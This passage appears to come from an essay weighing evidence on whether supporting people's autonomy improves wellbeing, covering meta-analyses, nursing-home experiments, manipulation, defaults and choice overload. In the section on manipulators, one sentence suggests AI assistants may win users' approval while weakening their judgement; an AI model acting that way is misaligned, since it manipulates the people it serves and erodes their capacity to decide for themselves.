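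Offering choice, the technique that comes closest to leaving a decision with the patient, did not predict larger effects on anything the reviewers measured, including felt autonomy, and the estimates for health behaviour were slightly negative. Studies that avoided controlling language reported larger benefits for psychological health, by 0.44 at the end of treatment and 0.74 at follow-up, but not for behaviour. Giving reasons also went with larger benefits for psychological health at the end of treatment, but this link weakened once the reviewers allowed for whether the advice came from a credible source. The technique most clearly linked to larger benefits for behaviour was expressing confidence that the person can succeed, which supports competence.

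These comparisons are only suggestive. Testing 17 techniques against six results for behaviour and health made 102 comparisons. About five would be expected to reach significance by chance, and nine did. Three of those nine linked helping patients plan or solve problems with smaller, not larger, benefits for psychological health at follow-up or the end of treatment. Researchers also chose techniques for their own reasons, so a programme that avoided controlling language may have differed from the others in many ways. And a real effect of choice would be hard to detect if most programmes offered similar choices.

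The evidence on how support changes behaviour is also mixed. Sheeran and colleagues found that autonomous motivation and perceived competence statistically accounted for the programmes' effects on behaviour. Ntoumanis and colleagues compared results across studies and found that neither gains in motivation nor gains in need satisfaction predicted gains in behaviour at the end of treatment. After they removed one unusual study, larger gains in felt support and autonomous motivation were associated with larger gains in behaviour, but gains in need satisfaction still were not. Support is supposed to work by satisfying needs, so this is a gap in the account, though few studies measured both need satisfaction and behaviour.

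A trial could settle more of this by giving every patient the same advice, time and medication and varying only the choice or the wording. The physician studies of smoking came closest to this design, and they found that style had no direct effect on quitting. Newer programmes still tend to combine all these elements. *Testing a Machine Learning–Based Adaptive Motivational System for Socioeconomically Disadvantaged Smokers (Adapt2Quit)* (2025), for instance, describes a trial of computer-selected messages that again aim at all three needs.

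The comparison groups limit what the trials can show about paternalism. These groups received community care in the American smoking trial, a leaflet in the Hong Kong smoking trial, and ordinary physiotherapy in the Dublin trial of back patients. None of these alternatives was designed to pressure anyone. A comparison with a leaflet therefore does not test the first premise of the convergence argument, which compares supportive guidance with controlling guidance. Ntoumanis and colleagues note that it would be unethical to assign people to punishment or abusive language, although researchers could test milder pressure, such as rewards for taking part.

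Adherence is also an odd measure of success for a theory about autonomy. Ntoumanis and colleagues point out that supporting a patient's autonomy includes accepting that she may decide not to change, a choice they call volitional non-adherence. Suppose a woman on hormone treatment discusses stopping with a supportive oncologist, then stops because the side effects are making her life less enjoyable. A trial of adherence would count this as a failure, even though her doctor respected her decision. Whether she is better off depends on how much better she feels and how much her risk of recurrence rises.

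## How strong the evidence on wellbeing is

The convergence claim is about how well people's lives go, so a test of it has to measure wellbeing, whether or not people follow advice. There is plenty of evidence on wellbeing, but most of it comes from surveys. Slemp and colleagues assembled the largest collection, the 881 samples and 443,556 people mentioned earlier. Those totals cover every outcome they examined, including school grades and sporting performance. Their wellbeing figures come from far fewer people, 17,000 to 20,000 for autonomy support and under 3,000 for support for competence or relatedness.

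| Kind of support | Life satisfaction (ρ) | Positive mood (ρ) | Negative mood (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.42 (44 samples) | 0.39 (57) | −0.24 (52) |
| Competence | 0.46 (3) | 0.49 (6) | −0.34 (5) |
| Relatedness | 0.50 (6) | 0.50 (8) | −0.44 (6) |

Autonomy support and life satisfaction have a correlation of 0.42, which means that about 64 in 100 people who receive more autonomy support than the median are also more satisfied with their lives than the median. Slemp and colleagues call this strong because they count 0.35 as strong, based on 708 earlier meta-analytic correlations. Squaring 0.42 gives about 0.18, so autonomy support and life satisfaction share about 18% of their variation. Other things, such as health, money and temperament, account for the remaining 82% of the differences in life satisfaction, and autonomy support does not necessarily cause the 18%.

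### Whether autonomy matters in particular

Relatedness support did at least as well as autonomy support on all three measures. The confidence intervals overlap for life satisfaction, so that difference could be due to chance, but they do not overlap for negative mood. This matters for the dispute over paternalism because paternalists can also offer warmth.

Slemp and colleagues did not test which kind of support predicts wellbeing when the others are held constant, but their figures allow a rough calculation. Autonomy support and relatedness support correlate at 0.68. Holding relatedness support constant reduces the link between autonomy support and life satisfaction from 0.42 to about 0.15, whereas holding autonomy support constant reduces the link for relatedness support only from 0.50 to about 0.40. For negative mood, the link with autonomy support disappears when relatedness support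 is held constant. The estimate of 0.15 is uncertain because the correlations come from different samples, and only six of them measured both relatedness support and life satisfaction. Varying the correlation between those two measures across its confidence interval gives estimates from 0.02 to 0.26.

SDT researchers expect autonomy support and relatedness support to overlap. An adviser who takes someone's perspective will usually make that person feel cared for too, so holding relatedness support constant removes that part of the benefit. This is reasonable, but Slemp and colleagues' own analysis of the needs does little to support it. When the model included all three kinds of support, autonomy support was almost unrelated to how connected people felt (β = 0.007). Autonomy support did correlate with felt autonomy (ρ = 0.57 overall), but much more weakly in health care (ρ = 0.23), possibly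 because patients have other reasons to feel that they are not in charge of their lives.

### Why the true effect is probably smaller

In many of these studies, the same person rates both her adviser and her own life. A good mood can raise both ratings, which inflates the correlation. The results for performance suggest by how much. Autonomy support correlated at 0.28 with performance when people rated themselves, but at 0.18 when a teacher or supervisor rated them and at 0.20 with objective measures such as test scores. If the correlation of 0.42 with life satisfaction is inflated in the same proportion, it should be nearer 0.3. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking both parties. *Parenting and adolescent anxiety within families*, for example, had parents and adolescents each rate how far the parents let the adolescents decide for themselves.

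Reverse causation is harder to rule out. More than 70% of the studies measured everything at a single point in time, and few of the rest had designs that could separate cause from effect. Experiments contributed almost nothing to the pooled figures, because Slemp and colleagues combined only correlations and left out differences between groups. They accept that teachers or doctors may be more supportive towards people who are already doing well.

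*Who plays a more crucial role in adolescent well‐being*, a 2026 study of 10- to 18-year-olds, shows how reverse causation can mislead. The researchers surveyed the same adolescents three times and compared each with their own usual level. Adolescents whose wellbeing was higher than usual later saw slightly more of their friends (β of about 0.03), but seeing more of their friends did not predict later wellbeing. Talking more with their parents did predict slightly higher wellbeing later (β also about 0.03). Neither activity is autonomy support, but someone who had surveyed these adolescents only once might have concluded that seeing friends made them happier. Reverse causation can also hide a benefit. If doctors give the most support to their unhappiest patients, support will look less useful than it is.

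Correcting for unreliable questionnaires raises the figures further. *A Review of Self-Determination Theory's Basic Psychological Needs at Work* (Van den Broeck, Ferris and colleagues, 2016) reports that employees' felt autonomy correlated with their life satisfaction at 0.23 before correction and 0.31 after it, which raises the shared variation from 5% to 10%. Correcting makes sense for estimating how closely two things are related once measurement noise is removed. But it does not separate a real link from one created by the respondent's mood, so it enlarges both.

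The links also weaken as the time between the two measurements grows. The correlation between autonomy support and felt autonomy fell by about 0.014 for each extra month, so a six-month gap would lower it by about 0.08. Slemp and colleagues take this as a sign that studies measuring both at the same time overstate the relationship. It could also mean that the benefit of support wears off, which would be a bigger problem for an adviser who sees someone once a year.

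The average effect is less useful because results vary so much between studies, although this variation does not push the average up or down. Sampling and measurement error could typically explain less than 10% of it. Some of the rest comes from the questionnaires, since researchers had used as many as 60 to measure autonomy support. In classrooms, autonomy support correlated with intrinsic motivation at 0.57 on one common family of questionnaires and at 0.17 on another. Doctors and teachers therefore cannot assume that the average applies to their own patients or pupils.

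Publication bias seems to be a smaller problem. Some checks suggested that 41% of the averages could be off by more than a fifth. When Slemp and colleagues combined all their checks, only six of 59 averages appeared to be off by that much, some too high and others too low. They did not actively search for unpublished studies or preregister their analysis, but they published their data and code.

On causation, Slemp and colleagues reply that experiments also suggest support improves wellbeing, and that the studies with a time lag treated support as the cause. The second point is weak, because researchers who assume that support comes first will design their studies that way. The point about experiments is stronger, and Howard, Bradshaw and Ryan (2025) also argue that intervention studies have strengthened the causal case. Ryan and colleagues consider the evidence on needs and wellbeing strong,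 but accept that meta-analyses have their own limits.

The health trials that Ntoumanis and colleagues pooled provide some evidence for the appeal. By the end of treatment, the programmes had raised felt support by 0.64 standard deviations and psychological health by 0.29. That is a rise in psychological health of 0.45 standard deviations for each standard deviation of felt support, very close to what a correlation of 0.42 would predict. But the comparison assumes that the programmes worked only by making people feel supported, and it holds only for the end of treatment.

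### The experiment in 89 countries

*A global experiment on motivating social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) shows how much a correlation and an experimental effect can differ among the same people. Between April and September 2020, researchers randomly assigned 25,718 people in 89 countries to read a supportive message about social distancing, a controlling one or none. Both messages gave the same basic information and recommendations. The supportive message also acknowledged how hard it is to change one's daily life, explained why distancing slows transmission and left readers some choice about how to do it. The controlling message used shame and words like "should" and "must".

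The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. Because trivial differences become statistically significant in so large a sample, they also decided beforehand to disregard any effect that was not clearly larger than a partial r of 0.025, or a d of about 0.05. (A partial r is a correlation with the other variables in the model held constant.)

People who valued distancing planned to keep it up for longer. Autonomous motivation correlated at 0.47 with intentions for the next six months, accounting for 22% of the variation. But the type of message made no difference to those intentions. On average, readers of the supportive message planned to avoid restaurants, gatherings and similar activities for 17.4 of the next 24 weeks, and readers of the controlling message for 17.6. Intentions for the following week did not differ either.

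The supportive message did lower defiance, the wish to resist the advice or do the opposite (partial r = −0.064). That is a d of about 0.13, so about 55 in 100 readers of the supportive message felt less defiant than the average reader of the controlling one. Defiance was no higher after the controlling message than after no message. The controlling message raised controlled motivation, and the supportive message seems to have raised it too. On a scale from 1 to 7, the averages were 4.68 after the controlling message, 4.58 after the supportive one and 4.34 with no message. Even a considerate reminder may make people feel that others will disapprove of them if they ignore it.

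The experiment hardly tested whether motivation influences what people intend to do, because spending two minutes reading a supportive message rather than a controlling one barely changed their autonomous motivation (partial r = 0.034). Even if motivation fully caused intentions, the expected effect on six-month intentions would have been about 0.034 × 0.47, or 0.016, which is below the threshold the researchers had set.

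The researchers give several reasons for this. Most participants already practised distancing and endorsed it, so there was little room for improvement, and they had already seen hundreds or even thousands of messages on the subject. Some faced obstacles that no message could remove, such as having to earn a living. Among the 1,981 people who took part within a month of their country's restrictions, the supportive message lowered defiance more (partial r = −0.217) and raised autonomous motivation (0.117), but intentions still did not differ. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so its results are better treated as a reason to run another experiment than as a finding.

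A single message cannot test the support a good adviser gives, which includes asking the smoker what she is worried about, changing the suggestion when she answers, and treating her kindly after a relapse. The experiment also measured intentions, not behaviour or wellbeing, so it does not show that support fails to make people happier. Still, it shows that a correlation of 0.47 among more than 25,000 people is very weak evidence of what an adviser can achieve by changing his wording.

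### Criticism of the theory and tests of necessity

Ryan co-wrote Slemp and colleagues' meta-analysis and the two defences of the theory just mentioned. This makes outside criticism more valuable, though it does not make those papers wrong. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, known for their theory of goal-setting, raised an early objection and are quoted at length in *Performance, incentives, and needs for autonomy, competence, and relatedness* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Nassrelgrgawi, 2016). Deci had listed deadlines, rewards, competition, surveillance and negative feedback among the things that undermine intrinsic motivation. Locke and Latham found it odd that the needs behind all human motivation could be so fragile that ordinary life would cancel them out.

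Cerasoli and colleagues answered by pooling 108 samples from work, school and similar settings. Satisfaction of each need correlated with better performance, at 0.28 for autonomy, 0.37 for competence and 0.25 for relatedness. The link persisted where incentives were directly tied to performance, though it was weaker (0.22) than where the tie was looser (0.45). So the needs do seem to matter in ordinary workplaces, but this evidence is again correlational, and it concerns performance rather than wellbeing.

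Van den Broeck and colleagues examined whether each need makes its own contribution to wellbeing. At work, the three needs together explained 46% of the variation in positive mood but only 15% of the variation in life satisfaction. Autonomy explained the least variation in life satisfaction and the most in burnout, engagement and job satisfaction. Feeling free at work may therefore matter much more for how people feel about their jobs than for how they feel about their lives. Van den Broeck and colleagues also criticize the most widely used questionnaire on needs at work. One of its items is "I enjoy the challenge my work provides", which is closer to a result of satisfied needs than to a need. With items like this, needs and wellbeing correlate partly because the two questionnaires measure the same thing. Van den Broeck has a stake in this criticism, having designed a rival questionnaire,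 but readers can easily check it by reading the items.

SDT holds that satisfying basic psychological needs helps people, but calling them needs also implies that people cannot thrive without them. An ordinary regression cannot test this stronger claim, because it lets more of one thing make up for less of another. Ding and Kuvaas (2025), in *Exploring the Necessary Roles of Basic Psychological Needs at Work*, used a method designed to test it. The method can be pictured as a graph with felt autonomy along the bottom, life satisfaction up the side, and a dot for each person. If autonomy is necessary, the upper left corner should be empty, because nobody with little autonomy will be very satisfied. The method measures the empty corner as a share of the whole graph. This share is also written d, but it is unrelated to the standardized difference, and 0.1 is a common threshold for treating the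 result as meaningful.

The results for energy at work were clear in a sample of 550 German employees and another of 417 British and American employees. The empty corner, where people with low autonomy and high energy would appear, took up 27% of the graph in the first sample and 26% in the second. For life satisfaction, it took up only 11% and 8%, and those figures leave out one person in each sample as an outlier. Including that person reduces the German figure to 7%, which is no longer significant. The other figure falls to zero, because someone with the lowest autonomy score also reported the highest life satisfaction.

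Ding and Kuvaas defend leaving out such cases by arguing that a need only has to be necessary for almost everyone. That is sensible for a psychological generalization, and a single odd answer may be a mistake, or the employee might have had plenty of autonomy outside work. But the convergence claim is that welfare and respect never conflict, and a paternalist would point to people who do well with little felt autonomy. Even for intrinsic motivation, where the results were stronger, some German employees reached the maximum with autonomy at only 3 on a scale from 1 to 5.

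Autonomy may also be a need in the sense of a basic motive. *Psychological needs as basic motives, not just experiential requirements* (2009) reports three studies in which people who felt short of autonomy, competence or relatedness came to want more of what they lacked. The studies support calling autonomy a motive, but they don't show how much better off people are once they get it.

### Experiments and longitudinal studies since 2025

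*Effects of Autonomy‐Supportive Music Instruction on Student Wellness* (Chen, 2026) is the most relevant recent trial. Chen randomly assigned whole classes of undergraduate music students in China to autonomy-supportive teaching or a control condition. Supportive teaching raised need satisfaction and autonomous motivation, and students with more of either reported greater wellness afterwards. Once Chen took both into account, the teaching no longer had a significant effect on wellness, as the theory predicts. The random assignment supports the claim that the teaching made students feel better, but it does not establish how, because Chen could not randomly assign need satisfaction or motivation.

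A 2025 laboratory experiment, *The impact of teachers’ autonomy support on students’ academic performance*, found far larger effects on mood. Students whose autonomy was supported reported more positive emotions (d = 1.85) and fewer negative ones (d = −1.25) than the control group, but their test scores did not improve significantly more. The experiment had only 42 participants, so the size of these effects is very uncertain. The difference in felt autonomy was very large (d = 4.20), so the two teaching styles must have differed much more than those of most real teachers do. The experiment is good evidence that teaching style can change how people feel during a lesson, but it provides little evidence about their lives afterwards.

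Other trials suggest that autonomy is hard to raise and is not always the need that matters. *Effectiveness of a team-level participatory approach aimed at improving sustainable employability* (2025) reports on a participatory programme for long-term care workers. Over 12 months, their sense of relatedness stayed steady while the control group's declined, but the programme had no significant effect on felt autonomy or competence. *Blood donation and subjective wellbeing* (2026) describes a randomized trial that raised need satisfaction among donors. The total effect on wellbeing was small and not significant, and the part explained by need satisfaction seemed to come from competence. The intervention was not designed to support autonomy, so the trial provides indirect evidence about premise 2 and none about premise 1.

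Following people day by day also gives better evidence about causes, because it compares each person with herself. In *Dynamic Links Between Daily Positive Parenting and Adolescent Well‐Being* (2026), adolescents whose parents generally gave more "positive behavior support" were in better moods and more satisfied with their lives. But on days when a parent gave more of it than usual, the adolescent was slightly less angry and otherwise no better off. This kind of parenting is not the same as autonomy support, and its benefits may take longer than a day to build up, though one would also expect this pattern if happier families simply differed from unhappier ones in many ways.

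### How much the evidence supports

There is strong evidence that people who feel supported, and whose needs are satisfied, report being happier. Too many studies have found this for it to be an accident of one questionnaire or setting. Experiments also provide fairly good evidence that advisers and teachers can change their style so that people feel more supported and, at least for a while, feel better.

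Supporting people's autonomy plausibly causes a lasting, though probably small, improvement in their wellbeing. The best trials tend to support this, but few of them follow people for long, and almost all rely on self-reports. Autonomy plausibly also contributes something beyond warmth and competent help, although there is less evidence for this than the theory's emphasis on autonomy would suggest.

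Premise 4 remains untested, because none of these studies randomly assigned people who were about to choose badly either to have their choice respected or to be pressured out of it, and then compared how their lives went. Surveys of life satisfaction are especially poorly suited to the question when the choice is dangerous, because they don't count the years lost by people who die early. For example, a smoker who feels respected may report a higher score every year until she dies of lung cancer at 60.

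## Feeling free and being in control

Most of the studies of wellbeing asked people how they felt about what they were doing, and few recorded who had made the decision. Asking about feelings suits SDT, because Ryan and colleagues link wellbeing and persistence to acting with a "sense of choice, ownership, and agency". But an adviser who leaves a decision to someone gives her the power to make it, and she could feel autonomous without having that power.

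Researchers usually measure felt autonomy by asking people how much they agree with statements about it. *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents’ Experiences* quotes a typical one: "I feel a sense of choice and freedom in the things I undertake". Another common item is "I feel that my decisions reflect what I really want". To measure a doctor's support for autonomy, researchers ask patients whether they feel the doctor has given them choices and options. A patient whose doctor described two treatments and concealed three others could honestly give the top score on all of these.

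### Autonomy and independence

Ryan and Deci defended their use of the word "autonomy" in a 2006 article, partly against critics who took it to mean freedom from outside influence. They replied that nobody would ever be autonomous in that sense, since other people and circumstances influence everything we do. Following philosophers such as Gerald Dworkin, they argued that autonomy depends on whether a person would, on reflection, endorse acting on the influence. A person can therefore be autonomous with only one option, if she fully agrees with it, and may have dozens without feeling that any of them is really hers.

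The distinction is useful in care homes, where hardly anyone is independent. *Autonomy among physically frail older people in nursing home settings* cites research showing that people can experience autonomy while relying on help with everyday activities. Of the 84 pieces of qualitative data in the aged-care review, 18 concerned "autonomous reliance", or depending on others willingly. But residents also wanted actual control over ordinary things, such as making their own beds and deciding what to eat. In *Older people's perceived autonomy in residential care*, a review of similar research, residents described autonomy as a sign of respect and said it improved their wellbeing.

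A person can willingly rely on someone else and still keep control. If the smoker asks her doctor to choose a treatment, she knows she has handed the choice over, and she can take it back next week. The table shows how felt autonomy and actual control can differ.

| | She controls the outcome | Someone else has settled the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| She feels free | She compares the patch, tablets and a support group with her doctor, and picks the group. | She gladly picks the patch, because her doctor prefers it and never mentioned the alternatives. |
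| She does not feel free | Nobody is pressing her, but she makes herself quit out of shame. | A hospital forbids her to smoke during her stay, and she resents it. |

The smoker who gladly picks the patch is the hard case for the convergence claim. Her doctor could also have steered her less crudely. He could have quoted the patch's success rate and the tablets' failure rate, or written the prescription for the patch before she arrived and asked whether she objected. She would keep more control in these versions, since she could still ask for the tablets, but the doctor would largely have determined the outcome. She might answer the questionnaire the same way in every version.

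### The nursing-home experiments

Some of the best-known experiments on actual control took place in American homes for older people in the 1970s. Langer and Rodin (1976), in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*, studied 91 residents on two floors of a home in Connecticut. The administrator told residents on one floor that they were responsible for themselves, offered them a plant to look after and let them choose which night to see a film. Residents on the other floor heard that the staff were responsible for them. They also received plants, but the nurses watered the plants and the staff chose each resident's film night.

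Three weeks later, the residents with more responsibility were more active and alert. Nurses judged that 93% of them had improved overall, compared with 21% on the other floor. *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, in the World Database of Happiness, reports happiness for only 45 residents. Average happiness rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the floor with more responsibility and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the other, so the two changes differed by 0.49.

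It's hard to say what caused the improvement. The residents gained little actual control, only a plant and a choice of film night, and they were also given an encouraging talk. The experiment did not show that they felt more in control either. Their answers to questions about this did not change significantly, and more than a fifth said they did not understand what the researchers meant by control.

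A more basic weakness in the design was that Langer and Rodin assigned the talks at random to whole floors rather than to individual residents. They chose two floors with similar residents, but Hall, in *Hotels and houseplants*, points out that one floor may have had better staff or more sunshine. With only one floor in each group, no statistical test can separate the effect of the talk from the effect of the floor.

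The follow-up made the study famous. Eighteen months later, 7 of the 47 residents given more responsibility had died (15%), compared with 13 of the 44 others (30%). According to Green (2014), a psychologist who looked up Rodin and Langer's published erratum, the test statistic was z = 1.74, which means that chance alone would produce so large a difference in about eight of a hundred such studies. Rodin and Langer had originally miscalculated it as 3.14, which would have meant about two in a thousand.

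Hall takes the correction to mean that the treatment had no true effect on mortality, but the data are also consistent with a large benefit or a small harm. If one ignores the problem with the floors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 more deaths per 100 residents to about 32 fewer. McKelvie (2014), another psychologist, replied to Green that deaths were only a small part of the results and that the rest still looked respectable. He is right that the erratum does not change the ratings of mood and activity, but those ratings depend on the same two floors. Despite the correction, *The distinctiveness of human aging II*, published in 2026, still cites the work as a demonstration of health benefits.

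Schulz's experiment, also published in 1976, had a better design for separating control from other benefits. He randomly assigned 40 residents of a retirement home to four groups, and students visited three of them over about two months:

- One group decided when the visits took place and how long they lasted.
- Another could not decide, but knew in advance when the student would come and how long the visit would last.
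- A third received the same amount of visiting without warning.
- The fourth received no visits.

Residents who controlled their visits did better on measures of health, mood and activity than those who had surprise visits or none. So did residents who only knew when to expect a visitor, and they did not differ significantly from those who controlled their visits. Anyone who controls an event can also predict it, so the benefit of control in other studies may come partly from knowing what will happen. A paternalist can also make events predictable, for example by telling a patient exactly what will happen and when. However, the groups had only about ten people each, so the experiment could reliably detect a difference between them only if d was about 1.3 or more. It therefore cannot rule out an extra benefit from control.

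The benefits did not last. Schulz and Hanusa (1978) followed the residents up 24, 30 and 42 months after the study. The two groups that had gained from the visits had declined sharply once the visits ended, while the other two had stayed fairly stable. Schulz and Hanusa suggested that Langer and Rodin's residents had learned to see themselves as capable, whereas these residents had depended on a visitor who then stopped coming. This explanation is plausible, but few residents were left to compare by then. If the decline was real, giving people control for a while and then taking it away may do more harm than never offering it.

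Later work has not separated feeling free from being in control either. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* compared 14 residents who received both an encouraging message and real opportunities for control with 14 who heard about the home's commitment to caring for them. Either the message or the opportunities could have caused the rise in perceived competence and self-esteem. To isolate the effect of actual control, researchers could let two groups vote on the week's menu and have the kitchen secretly ignore one group's votes. If both groups felt equally free and happy, actual control would have added nothing to their wellbeing, at least while the deception went unnoticed.

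### Could a manipulator do as well?

A critic of the convergence claim can turn the focus on feelings into an argument:

1. Autonomy support improves wellbeing by making people feel free, capable and connected to others.
2. A skilled manipulator can produce the same feelings while settling the outcome himself.

Conclusion: the benefits to wellbeing give an adviser no reason to prefer respect to skilled manipulation.

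The conclusion leaves open whether manipulation is wrong, but anyone who objects to it will need a reason other than the questionnaire results. The conclusion also casts doubt on the convergence claim, because when the smoker would choose badly, a manipulator can give her the same feelings as good guidance and a better outcome than her own choice.

There is some evidence for premise 2. Perlmuter and Monty (1977), in *Control: Fact or Fantasy?*, describe experiments with humans and animals in which the mere illusion of control improved performance. This is evidence about performance rather than wellbeing, but it suggests that believing you have control can have effects whether or not you have it. In 1979, Alloy and Abramson asked students to judge how much control a button gave them over a light. The students' judgments generally rose with their actual control. But when the light came on often,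 or when they were winning money, students who were not depressed tended to think they had some control even when they had none. If this holds outside the laboratory, people are easiest to fool about their control when things are going well, and a well-meaning manipulator tries to make things go well for them. The same may be true in conversations with AI assistants that users approve of but that weaken their judgement.

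Defenders of the convergence claim can reply that people eventually discover the deception. The smoker might read about the tablets, realize that her doctor hid them and stop trusting him. The strength of this reply depends on how likely she is to find out and how much that would hurt her. Suppose manipulation improves her outcome by *g*, discovery would harm her by *c*, and the chance of discovery is *p*. Manipulation then leaves her better off on average whenever *g* is greater than *p* × *c*. If discovery would harm her five times as much as the better outcome would help her, manipulation still leaves her better off on average as long as the chance of discovery is below one in five.

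The reply is therefore strongest where people meet often, have much to lose from broken trust and can check what they hear. A family doctor who lies to patients for years will probably be caught, and other patients may stop believing their own doctors. The reply is much weaker for a single consultation, or for an option the patient never hears about. When the better outcome is avoiding death from lung cancer, *g* may be larger than *c*, so manipulation would do more good than harm even if discovery were certain.

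SDT researchers can instead reply that the manipulated smoker is not really autonomous. Ryan, Deci and colleagues (2021) describe a person acting autonomously as willingly engaged "with awareness and congruence", meaning that she knows what she is doing and that it fits her values. A smoker who has never heard of the tablets lacks some of that awareness. She also might not endorse her choice if she learned how the doctor had brought it about.

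This defends the theory's definition but not the evidence. The usual questionnaires do not test whether people know their options or who selected them, so a high score from the deceived smoker counts as felt autonomy just as much as one from a fully informed smoker. To use the definition against the manipulator, SDT researchers would have to show that informed endorsement makes people happier than uninformed endorsement, which the surveys cannot do.

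People are not always reliable judges of what they endorse. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then used a conjuring trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches, and many explained their "choice" by pointing to features of the face they had rejected. People would probably notice more often when the choice mattered more to them, as with medical treatment. Still, asking someone to reflect on a decision may not reveal that somebody else made it.

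The endorsement test also does not rule out every manipulation. After ten years without cigarettes, the smoker might learn exactly how the doctor manipulated her and say she is glad it happened. She may well mean it, but being glad of the result does not show that she had authorized the method.

A more practical reply is that advisers find honesty easier than deception. The simplest way to make people feel they have a choice is usually to give them one, and few doctors could fake it convincingly with every patient. This is a good reason to train doctors to be supportive rather than manipulative, but it would not apply to anyone who was good enough at deception.

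### Nudges and defaults

A nudge changes how options are presented without removing any of them or making any much harder or more expensive to choose. The best-known kind is the default, which takes effect unless a person chooses something else. In 2001, Madrian and Shea described an American company that began to enrol new employees in its retirement savings plan automatically. About 86% took part, compared with 49% of employees with similar tenure who had joined before the change and had to sign up themselves. Employees could still leave the plan or change how much they saved, but many stayed at the default contribution of 3% of pay, which for some was probably less than they would otherwise have chosen.

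Defaults do not fit neatly into SDT's two kinds of guidance. The company did not shame, threaten or reward anyone, so automatic enrolment was hardly controlling guidance. But a company can set a default without giving reasons or taking its employees' perspective, and defaults often work because people never get round to considering the alternatives. Someone can therefore leave a default unchanged without endorsing it. An employee who had always meant to save may welcome being enrolled, while one who is paying off an expensive loan may not notice the deductions for months.

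In experiments on nudges published in 2020 and 2021, Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder found that people who imagined facing a default expected it to reduce their sense of autonomy, but people who actually faced one reported about as much autonomy as those who did not. These results ease the worry that defaults make people feel pushed around. They do not show that defaults leave people in control, because someone who never notices a default has no reason to feel less free.

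Advisers may be able to influence people without hiding it. In 2015, Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document stating what medical care they would want at the end of life. Some answers were already selected on the form. Telling people about the default, and that it might influence them, did not significantly weaken its effect. A doctor could tell the smoker that he has written a prescription for the patch because it suits most of his patients, that tablets and groups work about as well, and that he will happily change the prescription. He would still be influencing her, but she would know how, and she would know her options.

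Making the patient choose for herself would not always be more respectful. If she is tired and trusts her doctor, she may prefer to let him choose, and insisting that she compare all three treatments would override that preference. The doctor can find out what she prefers by asking her. If he sets a default without telling her, he is only guessing that she would have let him decide.

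## Too many options and cultural differences

Choice seems to be a burden for a tired patient who would rather let her doctor decide. If many people are like her, giving them more choice could leave them worse off. Another objection is that autonomy is a Western value, so guidance that works in Canada may do little for people in China. Either objection could defeat the claim that autonomy support helps everyone, but testing them requires different evidence.

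### What choice does for motivation

*The Effects of Choice on Intrinsic Motivation and Related Outcomes* (Patall, Cooper and Robinson, 2008) pooled 41 studies in which researchers gave some people a choice about a task and others none. In a well-known example from 1978, some participants picked three puzzles out of six, while others were assigned three. Those who had a choice spent more of their free time on the puzzles afterwards. Across the studies, choice raised intrinsic motivation by d = 0.30, so about 62 in 100 people with a choice were more motivated than the average person without one. The estimate fell to between 0.21 and 0.24 after a correction for studies that seemed to be missing. Choice also made people feel more competent (d = 0.59) but had no clear effect on how much they learned.

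SDT researchers expect choice to help most when it lets people act on their own values and interests, but the largest effects came from choices that had little to do with the task, such as the music for an aerobics class (0.59). Choosing between whole activities had a much smaller effect (0.16). The difference between types of choice was significant in only one of the two statistical models, so it may not be real, but the results don't support the idea that weightier choices motivate people more. The benefit disappeared when participants received a separate reward for the task (−0.01).

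The effect was largest when people made two to four choices in a row (0.61), and smaller when they made one (0.21) or five or more (0.32). Only one of the studies measured satisfaction, and it found an effect of 0.08. The experiments therefore show that a little choice makes people keener on puzzles and exercise classes, but they don't show that it makes people's lives better.

### Choice overload

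The best-known evidence that choice can be a burden comes from a grocery shop in California. In 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper reported that more shoppers stopped at a tasting table with 24 jams than at one with six. But only 3% of those who stopped at the 24-jam table bought a jam, compared with 30% at the six-jam table. In another of their studies, people chose a chocolate from either six or 30. Those offered 30 enjoyed choosing more but were less satisfied with the chocolate (5.5 versus 6.3 out of 7).

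Benjamin Scheibehenne repeated the jam study with 504 shoppers in Germany and found almost no difference. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) then pooled 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 people. The average effect was d = 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12), where a positive number means that more options made things worse.

The average effect was near zero, but the results varied enough to suggest that extra options help some people and harm others, rather than never mattering. The true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.35. If they follow a normal distribution, extra options would have a harmful effect of at least 0.2 in about 30% of settings and a beneficial effect of at least 0.2 in about 26%. These percentages are rough, because a few studies with extreme results in both directions account for much of the variation.

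Part of the difference depends on whether people already know what they want. In a 2003 experiment by Alexander Chernev, people did better choosing from 16 chocolates than from four if they had first described their ideal chocolate (d = −0.36), and worse if they had not (d = 0.72). In *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (2015), Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman pooled 99 results from 7,202 people and found that overload is more likely when the options are complex, the decision is difficult, people are unsure of their preferences, or they want to decide with little effort. Once they allowed for these conditions, the overall effect was significant.

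In *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, Zhang and Xu (2021) offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They argue that satisfaction rises with the number of options up to a peak and then falls, and that the peak comes later for some people than for others. Suppose one shopper is happiest with 10 jams to choose from and another with 20, and both lose satisfaction at the same rate on either side of their peak. The first will be happier with six jams than with 24, the second will be happier with 24, and the average of the two will show no effect.

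A later experiment with real shoppers suggests that the peak can come with very few options. UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers* describes a trial on Alibaba, the Chinese shopping platform, with more than 1.6 million people who had asked a seller about a product but not bought it. They received a follow-up message showing between one and four products, and messages with two led to the most purchases. But purchases matter more to the seller than to the shopper, who may be better off not buying.

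A patient with a new diagnosis meets most of the conditions for overload, because treatments are complex, the decision is hard and she has had no time to form preferences. That doesn't mean someone else should decide. Her doctor can ask what matters most to her, describe the two or three treatments that fit, recommend one and mention that there are others. He can also remind her that the choice is hers. According to IESE Insight, a business-school publication, such reminders can raise shoppers' satisfaction, whereas narrowing their attention to fewer options can threaten their sense of autonomy.

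### Patients who want the doctor to decide

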